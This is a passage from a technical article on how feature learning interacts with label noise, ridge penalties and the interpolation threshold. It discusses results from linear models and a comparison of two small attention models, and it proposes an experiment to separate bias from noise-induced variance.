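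In this model, interpolating label noise adds exactly the same error with learned features as without them, even though the noise has shaped the features. This error is σ²ψ/(1 − ψ), where ψ = n/d. With five times as many dimensions as examples, it is 0.25σ² both before and after the gradient step.

Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that, with a ridge, the learned kernel's prediction is the original kernel's prediction multiplied by a constant that is greater than one and the same for every input. The ridge shrinks predictions towards zero, and the learned features scale them back up. This reduces the bias, because the ridge made the average prediction too small, but increases the variance, because scaling up the predictions also scales up their spread. The constant depends on σ², so label noise changes the average prediction, which does not happen with a fixed kernel.

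The bias-variance trade-off depends on the data. The inputs in the model are Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction except one, called the spike, which has variance 1 + γ. The strength of the spike is γ, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the spike and the target's direction. The ratio ρ²/σ² acts as a signal-to-noise ratio.

For ψ = 0.2, γ = 10, σ² = 1 and ρ² = 0.25, their formulas give the following rates of change when one adds a very small ridge. The learned features come from a strong step (η²(1² + … + ℓ²)/d = 10).

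| Features | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | +0.75 | −1.12 | −0.37 |
| After one step | +0.20 | −0.77 | −0.57 |

The entries are changes per unit of ridge. A small ridge lowers the total error with both the initial and the learned features. With the learned features, most of the increase in bias disappears, but so does about a third of the reduction in variance. When alignment is weaker, the lost reduction in variance outweighs the avoided increase in bias. At ρ² = 0.05, the same ridge lowers the total error at a rate of 0.70 with the initial features and 0.51 with the learned ones.

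Let r = (1 + γψ)/(1 − ψ). Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that the best learned-feature predictor beats the best ridge regression on the initial features whenever

$$\frac{r^2}{\gamma(1+\gamma)} \;<\; \frac{\rho^2}{\sigma^2} \;<\; \frac{r^3}{\gamma(1+\gamma)}.$$

At ψ = 0.2 and γ = 10, r is 3.75, so the signal-to-noise ratio has to lie between 0.13 and 0.48. With σ² = 1, the cosine between the spike and the target is between 0.36 and 0.69. The upper limit comes from the proof, which requires a small ridge to help the initial features, and the advantage may continue above that limit. As the spike gets stronger, the lower limit falls towards ψ²/(1 − ψ)², about 0.06 here, and the upper limit grows without bound.

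If the inputs have no spike, or the spike is at right angles to the target, one gradient step never helps. The best predictor is then ridge regression on the initial features with λ = σ².

### How far to trust the linear model

Simulations with 5,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples match the formulas, so the calculation itself is not in doubt. It is unclear which of its results hold in the networks people use.

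The exact tie without a ridge is the most fragile of these results. It depends on the network being linear, because a linear network can reweight directions in its input but cannot learn new functions of it. In a nonlinear network, a gradient step changes what the network can represent between the training points, and interpolators built on different features differ there. Ba and colleagues found that one large step can help such a network even when the inputs have no spike. The tie also requires fewer examples than input dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has more.

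The advantage inside the window was shown for a predictor with a ridge penalty, which does not interpolate. The result shows that learned features can help when labels are noisy, but not how they affect a network that fits those labels exactly. An analysis of one training step also doesn't cover the long period in which a network memorises individual mislabelled examples.

The trade of lower bias for higher variance is more likely to carry over, because its cause is general. When features adapt to the labels, the penalty shrinks the fitted signal less, but it also shrinks the fitted noise less. Atanasov and colleagues found that feature learning lowers the variance, but the two results concern different sources of variance. Bhandarkar and Hanin take the width to infinity first, which removes the variance from the initial weights. That variance dominated Atanasov and colleagues' experiments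 on polynomials, which had no label noise. Feature learning may well lower the variance from initial weights and raise the variance from label noise, in which case the net effect would depend on the width of the network and the amount of noise.

### The peak comes earlier with fewer weights to fit

Learned features can also move the interpolation threshold. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compared two small attention models, which are simplified versions of the transformers used in language models. Each model receives a prompt of worked examples from a single-index target and must predict the label of a new input. The hidden direction differs between tasks, so the model must infer it from the prompt without changing its weights.

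The kernel learner expands each 32-dimensional input into 559 fixed polynomial features and then applies attention to them, which gives it 559² = 312,481 weights to fit. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs, with 32² = 1,024 weights, and then passes the result through a learned one-dimensional function. Both learners trained on prompts from the same pool of 24 hidden directions, with label noise of variance 0.01.

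Each learner's error peaked when it had about as many training prompts as weights, which was about a thousand for the feature learner and about 300,000 for the kernel learner. Gu and colleagues measured the errors between the two peaks and beyond the second. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Training prompts | Learner | Error on the 24 training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
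| 36,864 | Feature | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 36,864 | Kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |

Between the peaks, the feature learner did better both on new prompts from the training tasks and on new tasks. With 1.2 million prompts, the kernel learner did better on new prompts from the training tasks, where its extra weights are useful, but still did much worse on new tasks. With very few prompts, the kernel learner can do better on new tasks too, because the feature learner is then near its own peak. A comparison at one sample size could favour either model, depending on which was close to its threshold.

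The feature learner can also work with shorter prompts. In the limit of unlimited training data and task variety, it can recover the whole target from a number of worked examples proportional to the dimension d, while the kernel learner needs about d² examples to recover the quadratic part. But the feature learner tunes its output function to the prompt length used in training, so a different length at test time can make its predictions worse, whereas the kernel learner's predictions always improve with longer test prompts.

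The comparison is weaker evidence about feature learning under noise than the learners' names suggest. The two learners differ in architecture and have very different numbers of weights. In the experiments, the feature learner fits its attention weights by a nearly ridgeless linear regression on fixed quantities, and learns the output function afterwards. Its first peak is therefore an ordinary linear-regression peak, which the learned output function reduces but does not remove. At both sample sizes in the table, the feature learner is also trained on far more prompts than it has weights, so it cannot interpolate its labels, whereas the kernel learner can come close at the smaller size.

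### What remains unmeasured

No one appears to have published the experiment that would settle this point. It would involve training one architecture to interpolate noisy labels at several output scales, then splitting the resulting error by source. The grid of Atanasov and colleagues comes closest, and only the label noise is missing.

Measuring the variance due to label noise would take a manageable amount of compute. For each combination of training inputs and initial weights, an experimenter would train two networks with independent draws of the label noise. Half the average squared difference between their outputs is the total variance due to noise. This would take 800 networks for each setting where Atanasov and colleagues trained 400. Repeating the experiment with another σ² and another target would also test the two kernel predictions that follow from linearity alone. Averaging the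 outputs over initial weights before taking the difference would show how much of the noise variance an ensemble can remove.

Bias needs to be checked separately from variance. If a network's average prediction over many draws of the label noise differs from its prediction when trained on clean labels, the noise has damaged the features, and averaging over more draws would not remove the difference.

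The noise has to be artificial, because an experimenter cannot redraw the mistakes already in a data set. Resampling one data set with replacement, as Neal and colleagues did, would not be enough, because a mislabelled photograph would have the same wrong label in every training set that included it, and part of the noise would appear as bias. Each run must also reach almost zero training error. Otherwise, networks that stop before they fit the noise, as those of Boursier and Flammarion did, would be mistaken for harmless interpolators.
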